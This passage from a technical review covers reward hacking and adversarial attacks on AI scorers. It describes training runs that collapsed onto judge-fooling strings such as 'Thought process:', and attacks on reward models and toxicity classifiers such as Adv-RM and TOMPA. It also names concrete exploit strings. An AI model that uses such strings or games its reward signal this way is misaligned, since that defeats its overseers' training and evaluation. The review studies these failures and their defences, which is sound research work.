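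Exploitability in that run was negative, because true toxicity improved more than the scores did. Excluding false alarms, the share of replies in which the classifiers detected toxicity fell on average from about 13% before training to 3% afterward. That is an improvement of 10 points, while the annotators' figure improved by 33. The policy evidently became more polite in general, including in ways the classifiers couldn't detect, rather than learning to hide its insults. It started out far more toxic than an ordinary model, so the result may not carry over to milder cases.

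Wen and colleagues also hardened a classifier by training it on 4,000 labeled replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from their policy. It detected 79% of the policy's toxic replies, compared with 10% for the classifier used in the reward. Most of the improvement did not depend on the policy's own replies, since a version trained without them still detected 72%. They do not report training a new policy against the hardened classifier, so how easily a policy could exploit it is unknown.

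### Why the policies did not misspell

None of these studies reports a policy that learned to get past a classifier by misspelling words or putting dots inside them. Wen and colleagues' list of techniques consists almost entirely of figures of speech, and the only item that goes beyond wording is "visual signs". Faal and colleagues' unpenalized policy wrote broken words, but "cour" and "prec" are fragments repeated as filler and don't disguise an insult.

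Attackers misspell insults because a misspelling such as "idiiot" can lower the toxicity score while leaving the insult readable. A policy rewarded for low toxicity doesn't need the misspelling, since it can leave the insult out. Ordinary polite text scores even lower than the misspelled insult, and a language model is far more likely to write it, so the best-policy formula gives polite text a higher probability.

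Wen and colleagues' policy did have an incentive to keep the insult, but sarcasm and euphemism disguised it better than misspelling. Perspective gave two such replies printed in the paper scores of 3% and 5%, well below the 20% that Hosseini and colleagues got with "idiiot", though the comparison is rough because the texts and the versions of Perspective differ. Sarcasm is also common in the text that language models learn from, and the examples from GPT-3.5 had made it more common. Training therefore reinforced a technique the policy was already using in a large share of its replies. A policy that started out disguising swear words with asterisks, as many people do online, might learn a character-level trick instead.

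### Prompts that draw out toxic text

In automated red teaming, the policy writes prompts and another model answers them. The reward depends on the answer, so the policy has to influence the scorer indirectly. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one GPT-2 model to write prompts that would make a larger GPT-2 produce toxic text. They first sampled 80,000 sentences from the larger model, labeled them with an existing toxicity classifier instead of human readers, and trained five new classifiers on the labels to supply the reward.

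The reward also included a diversity term, which was larger when the target model's internal representations of the prompts in a batch differed more. With this term, the share of the target's output that the labeling classifier rated toxic rose from under 1% to an average of 31% over two runs. Without it, the policy collapsed to prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the answers were toxic. It is unclear whether these prompts had fooled the five reward classifiers or training had become stuck.

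Judging by the printed examples, the successful prompts did draw out abuse, but the 31% may be too high. The labeling classifier counted a sentence as toxic if it gave at least a 10% probability of toxicity. The policies also settled on men, women, gay people and police officers as subjects. Because of the identity-term weakness, rewarding high toxicity scores also rewards mentions of these groups. Separating real abuse from harmless mentions would require human labels, but the experiment used a classifier instead.

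Casper and colleagues found clearer exploits when they used the same method to make GPT-3 write false statements. They compared three sets of reward classifiers trained on different labels.

| Source of the labels | GPT-3 output classed as false, before | With the policy's prompts | What GPT-3 wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text that was neither true nor false |
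| ChatGPT's labels for GPT-3's own statements | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense |
| Human labels for the same statements | 30% | 74% | Garbled political text, often on themes of misinformation |

With the CREAK and ChatGPT labels, the prompts elicited text that fooled the classifiers instead of false claims. CREAK has only two labels, so classifiers trained on it could not label a violent fragment as "not a claim". The human labelers could choose "neither", and Casper and colleagues think this made the classifier trained on their labels harder to exploit. The third option can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT had it too and the classifier trained on its labels was still fooled.

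Accuracy on held-out examples would have been a poor guide to which classifier to use. The CREAK classifiers recognized 75% of false statements, the ones trained on ChatGPT's labels 63%, and the ones trained on human labels 44%. Each set was tested on its own kind of label, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the classifiers with lower scores worked better as rewards. The researchers judged that the classifiers trained on human labels worked better by reading the outputs, which contain few complete statements that anyone could check.

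The diversity term mattered here too, because without it 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. The term kept the policy from settling on one prompt, but the policy still exploited the two weaker sets of classifiers in many different ways.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers who need a toxicity reward can already train one from a language model's judgments, but policies can exploit these rewards too. In *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a policy rewarded for toxicity by a reward model trained this way fell back on a few repetitive themes and lost coherence.

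The closure also limits what can be learned from the older experiments. Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without labeling the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which a later version rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. The misspelling attacks of 2017 and 2018 and the policies trained in 2023 therefore probably faced quite different classifiers, even though both sets of papers call the scorer Perspective.

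After December, no one will be able to attack the version of Perspective that Wu and colleagues used as a reward, or train another policy against it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but a new policy or attack would produce text outside that set. A classifier trained to imitate the published scores could score the new text, although its weaknesses might differ from Perspective's.

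## Training runs that collapsed onto strings that fool the scorer

In two ordinary training runs, one against a translation metric and the other against a language-model judge, the policy settled on a fixed string. Researchers then tested each string on unrelated inputs and found that it fooled the scorer there too. These strings are universal triggers, although nobody had been looking for one. Ziegler and colleagues used a different kind of scorer, and nobody checked whether the gibberish from their unpenalized policies would also raise the score of other texts.

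### A translation model that wrote hotel reviews

A translation metric usually scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. Older metrics such as BLEU count shared words and phrases. Newer ones use a language model to compare meanings, and they agree better with human ratings. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models on six metrics, one of them in two versions, translating between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish in both directions.

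Each model first learned to translate in the normal way, by making the reference translations more likely. The researchers then switched to minimum risk training, which minimizes

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

where *x* is a source sentence, *y* its reference translation, *ŷ* a candidate translation and θ the model's weights. The loss Δ shrinks as the metric's score rises. No one can sum over every possible translation, so the set 𝒴(*x*) holds only 12 candidates, which a beam search picks for their high probability under the model. Minimizing the risk moves probability from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones.

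This amounts to policy training without a KL penalty. The main difference is that the candidates are the model's most likely translations rather than random samples, so a string can gain probability only once it ranks among the top 12 translations of some sentence.

Most of the runs trained normally, but when the metric was BLEURT, which builds on BERT and predicts human ratings, the English-to-German model stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it wrote the same few lines of German praising a hotel's location and staff, and for another 386 it wrote a version that differed by one capital letter, so the two versions made up 36% of the output. Both contain the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", or roughly "helphelpful". The average BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero.

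Yan and colleagues then scored the hotel text against unrelated references. BLEURT scores run roughly from 0 to 1, and the text scored 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence about sunshine.

BARTScore failed more crudely. It uses the probabilities that the language model BART assigns to the translation and the reference. The German-to-English model trained on it wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. Its two most common outputs, which differ only in the number of repetitions, appeared 278 times in the test. When trained on a variant of the metric, the model learned a suffix that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

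The researchers traced the hotel text to the English-German training data, which contains many hotel reviews with lines such as "The room was clean and comfortable." These reviews made hotel praise easy for the model to write. BLEURT's training data came partly from translation corpora, so they suspect that it had the same bias. In the best-policy formula, the hotel text had both a high reward and an unusually large prior mass, so it is more like the website notices that Khalifa and colleagues' policies repeated than like "zoning tapping fiennes". For BARTScore, they blame the metric's design, which favors text that is easy to generate, such as a repeated word.

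They tried two remedies on the English-to-German model. One mixed the original training loss back in:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The first term is the risk, and the second penalizes the model for assigning low probability to the reference translation. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the other metrics no longer fell. The second term works much like a KL penalty, except that it pulls the model toward the references rather than its own earlier behavior.

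The other remedy combined BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. The researchers measured repetition by the entropy of the test output. With BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination, it was 11.55 bits, which means practically none of the 3,003 sentences were repeats.

Neither remedy corrects BLEURT, which would still overrate the hotel text. Yan and colleagues evaluated the repaired models only with other metrics, and they acknowledge that this would miss a flaw the metrics share. Later metrics have similar problems. *Mending the Holes* (2026) gives examples of MetricX failures that led to reward hacking in reinforcement learning for translation.

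### Attacks on the same metrics

Later in 2023, Huang and Baldwin attacked BLEURT, BERTScore and COMET directly in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*. They edited 19,000 German-to-English machine translations. An attack succeeded if the edit lowered the score by more than one standard deviation while keeping the sentence about as fluent. In one example, changing "a large pot" to "a large casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.4 standard deviations, but human ratings by only about 1.

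The strongest attack on BLEURT replaced, inserted or merged words using a language model's suggestions, and it succeeded on about 99% of the translations. Character edits succeeded on only 7% to 12%. These rates overstate BLEURT's errors, because the attacks could change a sentence's meaning and people also gave many of the edited sentences lower ratings. Even so, metric scores fell significantly more than human ratings did in 25 of 36 combinations of metric, attack and test year.

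In these attacks, small edits lowered the score too much, whereas Yan and colleagues' models produced useless text that scored far too high. Huang and Baldwin also draw this distinction. A metric that penalizes small edits too heavily might push a translation model away from acceptable wordings, but it doesn't reward the model for writing the same string every time.

The German-to-English results illustrate that a metric can be vulnerable to word-level edits without causing models trained on it to collapse. BLEURT failed almost every test against such edits, yet the model that Yan and colleagues trained on it kept translating normally, and its BLEU score fell by only about 1%. BERTScore was just as easy to attack, and none of the models trained on it collapsed. A search for one string that scores well against many references, similar to Wallace and colleagues' attack on sentiment classifiers,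 would have matched these collapses more closely, but Huang and Baldwin did not try this.

### A policy that stopped at "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the second accident in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer 30,000 questions. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, received each question, the policy's response and a reference answer. It replied YES, for a reward of 1, or NO, for a reward of 0.

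During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. The researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:", and in another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct, although they contained no answer.

The run's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.01. Suppose the starting model gave the bare phrase as its whole response once in 10,000 times. The phrase would appear about a dozen times among the run's 120,000 responses even without reinforcement. A policy that always wrote it would diverge from the starting model by 9.2 nats, for a penalty of about 0.09, while each accepted response earned a reward of 1. The comparison is rough because the training algorithm also rescaled the rewards.

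Language models often begin a solution with such a phrase, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it. That is a much smaller change than learning to assemble a trigger from three unrelated rare words.

### Ten strings and twelve judges

Zhao and colleagues next tested ten strings on 12 judges, using five collections of questions. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers any question, so every YES is an error. The table gives the share of questions on which each judge made that error.

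| Judge | "Thought process:" on MATH, a set of school competition problems | Average over all strings and collections | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 88.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.8% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, fine-tuned to check answers | 55.2% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
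| OpenAI o1 | 10.8% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An average can hide a serious weakness. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of problems but never accepted a lone period.

Among the Qwen judges, the largest models were easier to fool than the mid-sized ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself and then compares its own solution, instead of the policy's, with the reference answer. It would then output YES for any response that doesn't interfere with this process. In support of this, leaving the question out of the prompt cut the 72B judge's average error on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. Prompting judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote did not reliably prevent errors, and on grade-school arithmetic problems it raised the 7B judge's average error from 12.8% to 87.6%.

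If this explanation is right, the openers are unlikely to fool a sentiment classifier, which has no question to solve and no reference answer. A sentiment classifier could still make the same kind of error, such as giving a high score to a stock opening phrase with nothing after it.

Some newer judges accept the openers much less often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted it on 3.2%, but accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%. The prompt in these tests left out the question, which may account for part of the improvement. The wording of the prompt can also matter a great deal. When the question was left out, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 12% of the MATH problems with Zhao and colleagues' prompt, and on 86% of Lyu and colleagues' problems with Lyu and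 colleagues' prompt.

### Retraining on truncated answers

To make a judge harder to fool, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing collection of 160,000 labeled responses. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B". They labeled these fragments NO, added them to the collection, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

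The smaller of the two hardened judges, with 7 billion parameters, accepted the ten strings on an average of 0.1% of questions, and on 2.9% in the worst case. None of the strings had appeared in the training data. The judge's agreement with human graders was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of the improvement, however, came from ordinary training. An earlier judge, based on the same Qwen model and trained on the 160,000 responses alone, had an average error of 1.1%, down from 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the truncated answers mainly reduced the worst-case error, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

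Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched more widely in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They collected short, natural-looking strings that fooled other judges and tried them on one of the hardened judges. On 2% to 10% of the questions, depending on the collection, at least one string worked. A search aimed at the hardened judge might have succeeded more often. Zhao and colleagues do not report training a new policy against either of their hardened judges, so their results measure resistance to known strings, not how exploitable the judges are.

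### Which came first

The policy produced the openers before they were known as an attack, so it did not rediscover them. Zhao and colleagues began testing judges because their run had collapsed, and they took the openers from its output. They then searched a collection of 1.5 million words and sentences for similar phrases. One phrase they found, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the grade-school arithmetic problems.

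*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a third accident that followed the same order. The researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems and scored its answers with an answer-checking model they had fine-tuned. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish. The researchers turned these two exploits into attack patterns, added 11 of their own, and tested the whole set on other judges.

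Attackers already knew that a fixed string could fool a judge before a policy singled out "Thought process:". Zhao and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on attacks against judges. In one, the attack added a universal phrase to poor responses, and in the other, it submitted the same kind of nonsense to every question. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) now lists openers like "Thought process:" alongside deliberate attacks, such as getting a model to put emojis in its responses. A policy that collapses onto "Thought process:" today would be rediscovering a known attack, but researchers learned that attack from an earlier policy.

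This order also affects how to interpret a match between policies and attacks. If a list of attacks includes strings copied from collapsed runs, later policies will match it more often, but the match will be weak evidence of whether a gradient search or a synonym swap would have found the same strings.

### How often runs collapse

We can't answer this question from case reports, because researchers are more likely to publish a run that collapsed than an uneventful one. Zhao and colleagues compare their collapsed run with one that did not collapse, but don't say how many runs they did in total.

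Yan and colleagues report successful runs as well as collapses, across 42 combinations of metric and translation direction. In seven combinations, BLEU fell by at least 97%. Five of these used BARTScore, and the other two used BLEURT for translation into German and into Chinese. Training with BLEURT for translation into Finnish halved the model's BLEU score. None of the 30 combinations with other metrics collapsed. An overall collapse rate of one in six would mean little, because it depends on how many bad metrics the researchers happened to include.

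The metric's score peaked after 1,050 to 5,750 training steps in the seven collapsed runs, and within 800 steps in every other run except BLEURT into Finnish. So a score that keeps rising long after it would normally level off may be a warning sign of collapse.

Repeating a run with different random seeds gives a better estimate of how often training collapses. Li, Wu and Liu used Qwen3-30B as the judge and trained policies with ten seeds on each of two sets of mathematics problems. Five runs collapsed on one set and three on the other. When they repeated the 20 runs with a hardened judge, none collapsed. A developer who made only one run with the unhardened judge would have had a better-than-even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

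The rate also depends on how often the policy already writes judge-fooling strings. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 known types in the output of a small Qwen model and found 19 instances in 174,760 responses. Three policies trained from the unmodified model never exploited the judge within 300 steps. The researchers then fine-tuned other copies to write such strings, with each type making up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. When they trained these copies on hard problems against various judges, 12 of 21 runs began exploiting the judge. In all 12, the first string to take over was the one with the highest product of the policy's rate of writing it and the judge's rate of accepting it. The string with the highest acceptance rate took over first in only six.

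None of the 12 runs on easy problems collapsed onto a string that fools the scorer. The training algorithm compares each response with others to the same question, so such a string gains little advantage when most honest answers are also rewarded. On hard problems, it may be the only response in its group that gets any reward.

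## Policies trained on purpose to fool a scorer

In the runs described so far, developers wanted good text and sometimes got an exploit. Other researchers have deliberately trained policies to cause scoring errors. They use similar training algorithms but reward wrong scores or change the kind of text the policy can write. Their results show which attacks policy training can find, which helps explain why ordinary training seldom finds them.

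### Early attacks on a spam filter and a film-review classifier

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, trained a model to rewrite spam so that a filter would accept it. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from individual words and ignores their order. Its examples of legitimate messages came from the emails of the energy company Enron. The reward was

$$r = \lambda\,p + (1-\lambda)\,s$$

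where *p* is the filter's probability that the rewritten message is legitimate and *s* measures how similar it is to the original. Wong tried values of λ from 0.5 to 0.95.

At first the policy made small edits, such as changing "get free life insurance quotes" to "get your online insurance quotes". The filter then rated the message 13 times as likely to be legitimate, but still rejected it because the probability had started at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Later the policy abandoned the original messages and wrote lists of words from Enron's business emails, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda", which Wong calls "Enronese". The reward allows this because it adds its two terms, so even with λ at 0.5, raising *p* from 0 to 1 makes up for a fall in similarity from 1 to 0. Every run then collapsed into repetitive text within four passes over the data.

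Enronese resembles the harmless words that Gröndahl and colleagues added to abusive messages, but the policy also removed the message it was supposed to disguise.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy used three reward terms in their attack on a classifier of IMDB film reviews:

$$r = (1-p_{\text{true}}) + 0.5\,S + 0.25\,L$$

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the classifier's probability for the correct label, *S* measures similarity in meaning, and *L* measures similarity in spelling. Separate neural networks estimated *S* and *L*. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on 5 million pairs of paraphrases in which they had randomly inserted, deleted or replaced some letters, so it could already paraphrase and misspell.

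After the practice alone, the model's attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 56%. After reinforcement learning, they cut it to 18.5%. DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that most influence the classifier, cut it to 28%. Human judges labeled 100 of the successful rewrites, and 94.6% of their labels matched the original sentiment. Vijayaraghavan and Roy did not compare their attack with TextFooler.

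Policies rewarded for low toxicity did not learn to misspell. This policy had already been trained to misspell, and its reward favored text close to the original, so it couldn't earn the maximum reward by writing a different opinion.

### Constraints that a high score cannot buy off

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* replaces the weighted sum with a strict rule. Its policy began as a paraphrasing model and learned to rewrite lines from film reviews and financial news. Let *V* be the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The reward was

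$$r = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta V)\bigr)$$

where δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check and 0 if it fails any of them. One model checks that the paraphrase does not contradict the original, another that the two are similar in meaning, and a third that the sentence is grammatical. Because δ multiplies the reward, no gain in fooling the classifier can pay for a failed check. Enronese would earn nothing.

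The reward reaches its maximum of 10 when the classifier's confidence drops by 29 percentage points, so a policy could get the full reward by lowering confidence from 99% to 70%, without changing the label. The researchers also applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.4, but they averaged the log ratio over the tokens of each text. The maximum reward could therefore offset an average log ratio of 25 nats per token, while a token with a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 has a log ratio of at most 11.5 nats. The checks probably did more than the penalty to keep the text readable.

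The policy also exploited gaps in the checks by writing very short fragments and by softening negative reviews with words such as "nonetheless". The researchers then required a similar length and banned such contrast phrases at the start or end of a sentence.

They then compared the policy with TextFooler and other word-editing attacks, which had to pass the same checks. The policy wrote 48 paraphrases of each text, and an attack counted as successful if at least one paraphrase fooled the classifier.

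| Attack | Success on film reviews | Success on financial news | Average classifier queries per text (film, financial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing model before reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 11.3% | 48, 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 50.9% | 52, 72 |
| Paraphrasing model after reinforcement learning | 85.5% | 88.1% | 48, 48 |
| Most successful word-editing attack | 93.9% | 91.2% | 976, 1,331 |

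The trained policy beat TextFooler with a similar number of queries, not counting the many it made during training. The figures come from the best of three runs, and results varied considerably with the random seed.

Many of the successes were not clear classifier errors. In a blind check of paraphrases of 41 financial sentences, three of the researchers judged that the policy had preserved the original sentiment 59% of the time, compared with 50% for the most successful word-editing attack. The untrained paraphrasing model always preserved the sentiment but rarely fooled the classifier.

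During training, the policy tried a much wider range of edits than TextFooler, which can only swap words. Its edits included synonym swaps, odd capitalization, extra punctuation, Unicode characters in place of letters, repeated phrases, inserted phone numbers and padding such as "and and and". Several of these are familiar from the attack literature, so a policy rewarded for fooling a sentiment classifier does rediscover known techniques. The researchers don't report how often each type of edit appeared or whether it worked.

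After training, the policy relied heavily on stock phrases. For a negative review saying that a film "suffers from unlikable characters", the eight printed paraphrases generated with beam search all end in "but there is something" or a cut-off version of it. The phrase hints at a redeeming quality, much like the banned "nonetheless". In the financial data, an announcement of ten job cuts became "the company will also see success in reducing a maximum of 10 jobs". The researchers call such recurring phrases universal adversarial examples, following Wallace and colleagues. Unlike "zoning tapping fiennes", they are ordinary English, and a reader might partly agree with the classifier's more favorable score.

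### How the form of the output shapes the attack

Two other attacks show how much the results depend on what the policy can write. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* describes a paraphrasing policy that attacked classifiers of sentiment, news topics, hate speech and offensive language. Half of its reward came from lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and half from a language model's estimate of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 discouraged odd text.

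The policy mostly produced fluent rewordings, such as changing "is the sole bright spot" to "the only bright spot of the movie is". A BERT classifier labeled 35% of the policy's texts correctly, compared with 64% for the same paraphrasing model without reinforcement learning. Human judges found that 72% of a small sample of the policy's successful attacks on film reviews kept the original sentiment, compared with 32% for the style-change attack StyleAdv.

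This experiment is the closest of these to an attack on a toxicity classifier, because it included hate speech and offensive language. However, the human check covered only film reviews, so we don't know how many of the hateful messages were still hateful after paraphrasing. For one combination of classifier and hate-speech data, the policy never learned an effective attack.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a policy that could only replace up to three tokens, using any entry in BERT's vocabulary. The target was a BERT classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. In these experiments, the reward was the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. The reward had no term for similar meaning because the limit on edits was supposed to keep the text close to the original.

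This policy found edits that look like typing errors. In one example, the classifier had correctly labeled the second sentence as following from the first, with 92% confidence, but no longer did after the policy changed "people." to "peopleg". On the standard SNLI test set, the attack reduced accuracy to 2.0% by changing 5.1% of the tokens, while TextFooler reduced it to 4.0% by changing 18.5%. Reinforcement learning added relatively little, since the same attack with an untrained policy already reduced accuracy to 5.7%.

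The paraphrasing policies mostly found rewordings and stock phrases, while the token-replacing policy found a character edit much like HotFlip's. A policy that completes film reviews is more like the paraphrasing policies than the token-replacing one, because it writes whole sentences and starts out strongly biased toward normal English.

### Rewarding disagreement between two scorers

All of these attacks start from a text with a known label. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes Adv-RM, an attack that starts from a prompt, as ordinary policy training does. The policy writes a whole response, and a second reward model helps identify responses that the target overrates. If *R*₁ is the target's score and *R*₂ the second model's, the attack reward is

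$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold *T* is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant *c* is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. The researchers put both models' scores on a common scale and set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model mattered much more than a very high one from the target.

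The attack needs both the threshold and the unequal weights. Suppose, for example, that λ is 10 and *T* is 0. A response that fools the target, scoring 1 on the target and −1 on the second model, earns 11. Without the threshold, a terrible response with scores of −1 and −3 would earn 29, even though it doesn't fool the target. With equal weights, an excellent response with scores of 6 and 3 would earn 3, more than the 2 earned by the response that fools the target. In the experiments, under a strict definition of success, the full attack worked 93% of the time. It worked 16% of the time without the unequal weights and never without the threshold.

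For a controlled test, the researchers followed Gao and colleagues' setup. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and attacked a target, one of the smaller reward models trained on its labels. Under the standard definition, an attack succeeds if the target scores the attack's response higher than a comparison response and the gold model scores it lower. The strict definition requires a target score above the starting model's average and a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below it. The researchers also treated as attacks the responses of a policy trained in the ordinary way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

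| Source of responses | Standard, training prompts | Strict, training prompts | Standard, test prompts | Strict, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimized ordinary policy | 8.31% | 2.85% | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| StyleAdv | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextFooler | 9.57% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.31% | 92.91% | 100% | 100% |

Policy training was able to find serious weaknesses in the scorer, but the over-optimized policy mostly missed them. Its responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In Adv-RM, a second model rewarded the policy for writing badly. Ordinary training has no such reward, so it doesn't favor a bad response over a good one with the same score.

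These success rates don't measure exploitability, which can be high even if a policy's responses never become worse than the starting model's. TextFooler's 0% under the strict definition is unsurprising, because swapping a few synonyms rarely turns a good response into a terrible one.

### Weaknesses in three widely used reward models

The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Four human annotators compared the responses without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often they judged an attack successful.

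| Target | TextFooler | Over-optimized ordinary policy | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model rewarded long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B one rewarded text without punctuation. Attack responses written for one model rarely worked on another, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Knowing one scorer's exploits may therefore be of little help in predicting another's, even when the same company made both.

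The results depended heavily on the judge. For the attack on the 70B Nemotron model, human annotators confirmed 83% of the successes, the language model DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The researchers suspect that the attack responses also fooled the language-model judges. An experiment that used Llama 405B as its only gold score would have missed most of the successes that the annotators confirmed.

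### Hardening against the attack

To harden a reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 successful attack responses with better-than-average responses from the starting model. They marked the attack response in each pair as the worse one, which required no human labeling. They then added the pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, Adv-RM could no longer find successful attacks.

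The hardened reward model was also a better training target. Policies trained against it stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a standard reward model. Their peak quality in the controlled setting was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality took longer to decline. Two rounds of hardening used about three times as much computing time as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

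Training the scorer to reject Adv-RM's responses also made it harder for an ordinary policy to exploit, even though most of the over-optimized policy's responses looked nothing like Adv-RM's. This is evidence that both kinds of response exploit a shared weakness in the scorer. But part of the benefit may come from showing the scorer more kinds of bad text. A rival method that added randomly chosen responses to other prompts as examples also worked well, although training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

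The attack depends on disagreement between the two reward models, so it can't find flaws they share. Their disagreement was most informative about quality on extreme outputs. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 on Adv-RM's responses, where greater disagreement usually meant worse text, but only −0.05 on the starting model's responses. Penalizing disagreement throughout an ordinary training run could therefore add mostly noise until the policy begins to write unusual text.

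### Taking away the preference for natural language

Adv-RM's policy wrote in the vocabulary it had learned, so most of its output was still recognizable language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* introduces an attack called TOMPA that removes this restriction. A language model represents each token by a number. TOMPA shuffles these numbers once, before training, and applies the same shuffle to everything the policy writes. The policy's token for "dog" might reach the scorer as "Concat".

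The effect is like that of a substitution cipher. If the policy writes a normal English sentence, the scorer reads nonsense. For the scorer to read normal English, the policy would have to write exactly the right nonsense. If Φ is the shuffle, the probability that the scorer receives a sequence *z* is approximately

$$q(z \mid x) = \pi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z) \mid x\bigr)$$

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the shuffle. Sequences that would be extremely rare in an ordinary run can now be common from the start, and normal English almost never appears.

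The researchers also removed the KL penalty. Training can still reinforce only text that the policy samples, but the shuffle changes which texts those are. The rest is ordinary policy training on 10,000 user prompts, with the reward model's score as the only reward. TOMPA needs neither the second model that Adv-RM uses nor the gradients that MINIMAL uses.

One target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers also attacked a related reward model built on Qwen3-8B. In a variant of the attack, they left the numbers unshuffled, and the target interpreted them using its own vocabulary, which differed from the policy's. As controls, they scored sequences of random tokens and answers written by GPT-5. They tested each attack on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each.

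| Text given to the reward model | Llama-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained policy, numbers read in another vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained policy, shuffled numbers | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

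One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy's response repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages. The Llama-based model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

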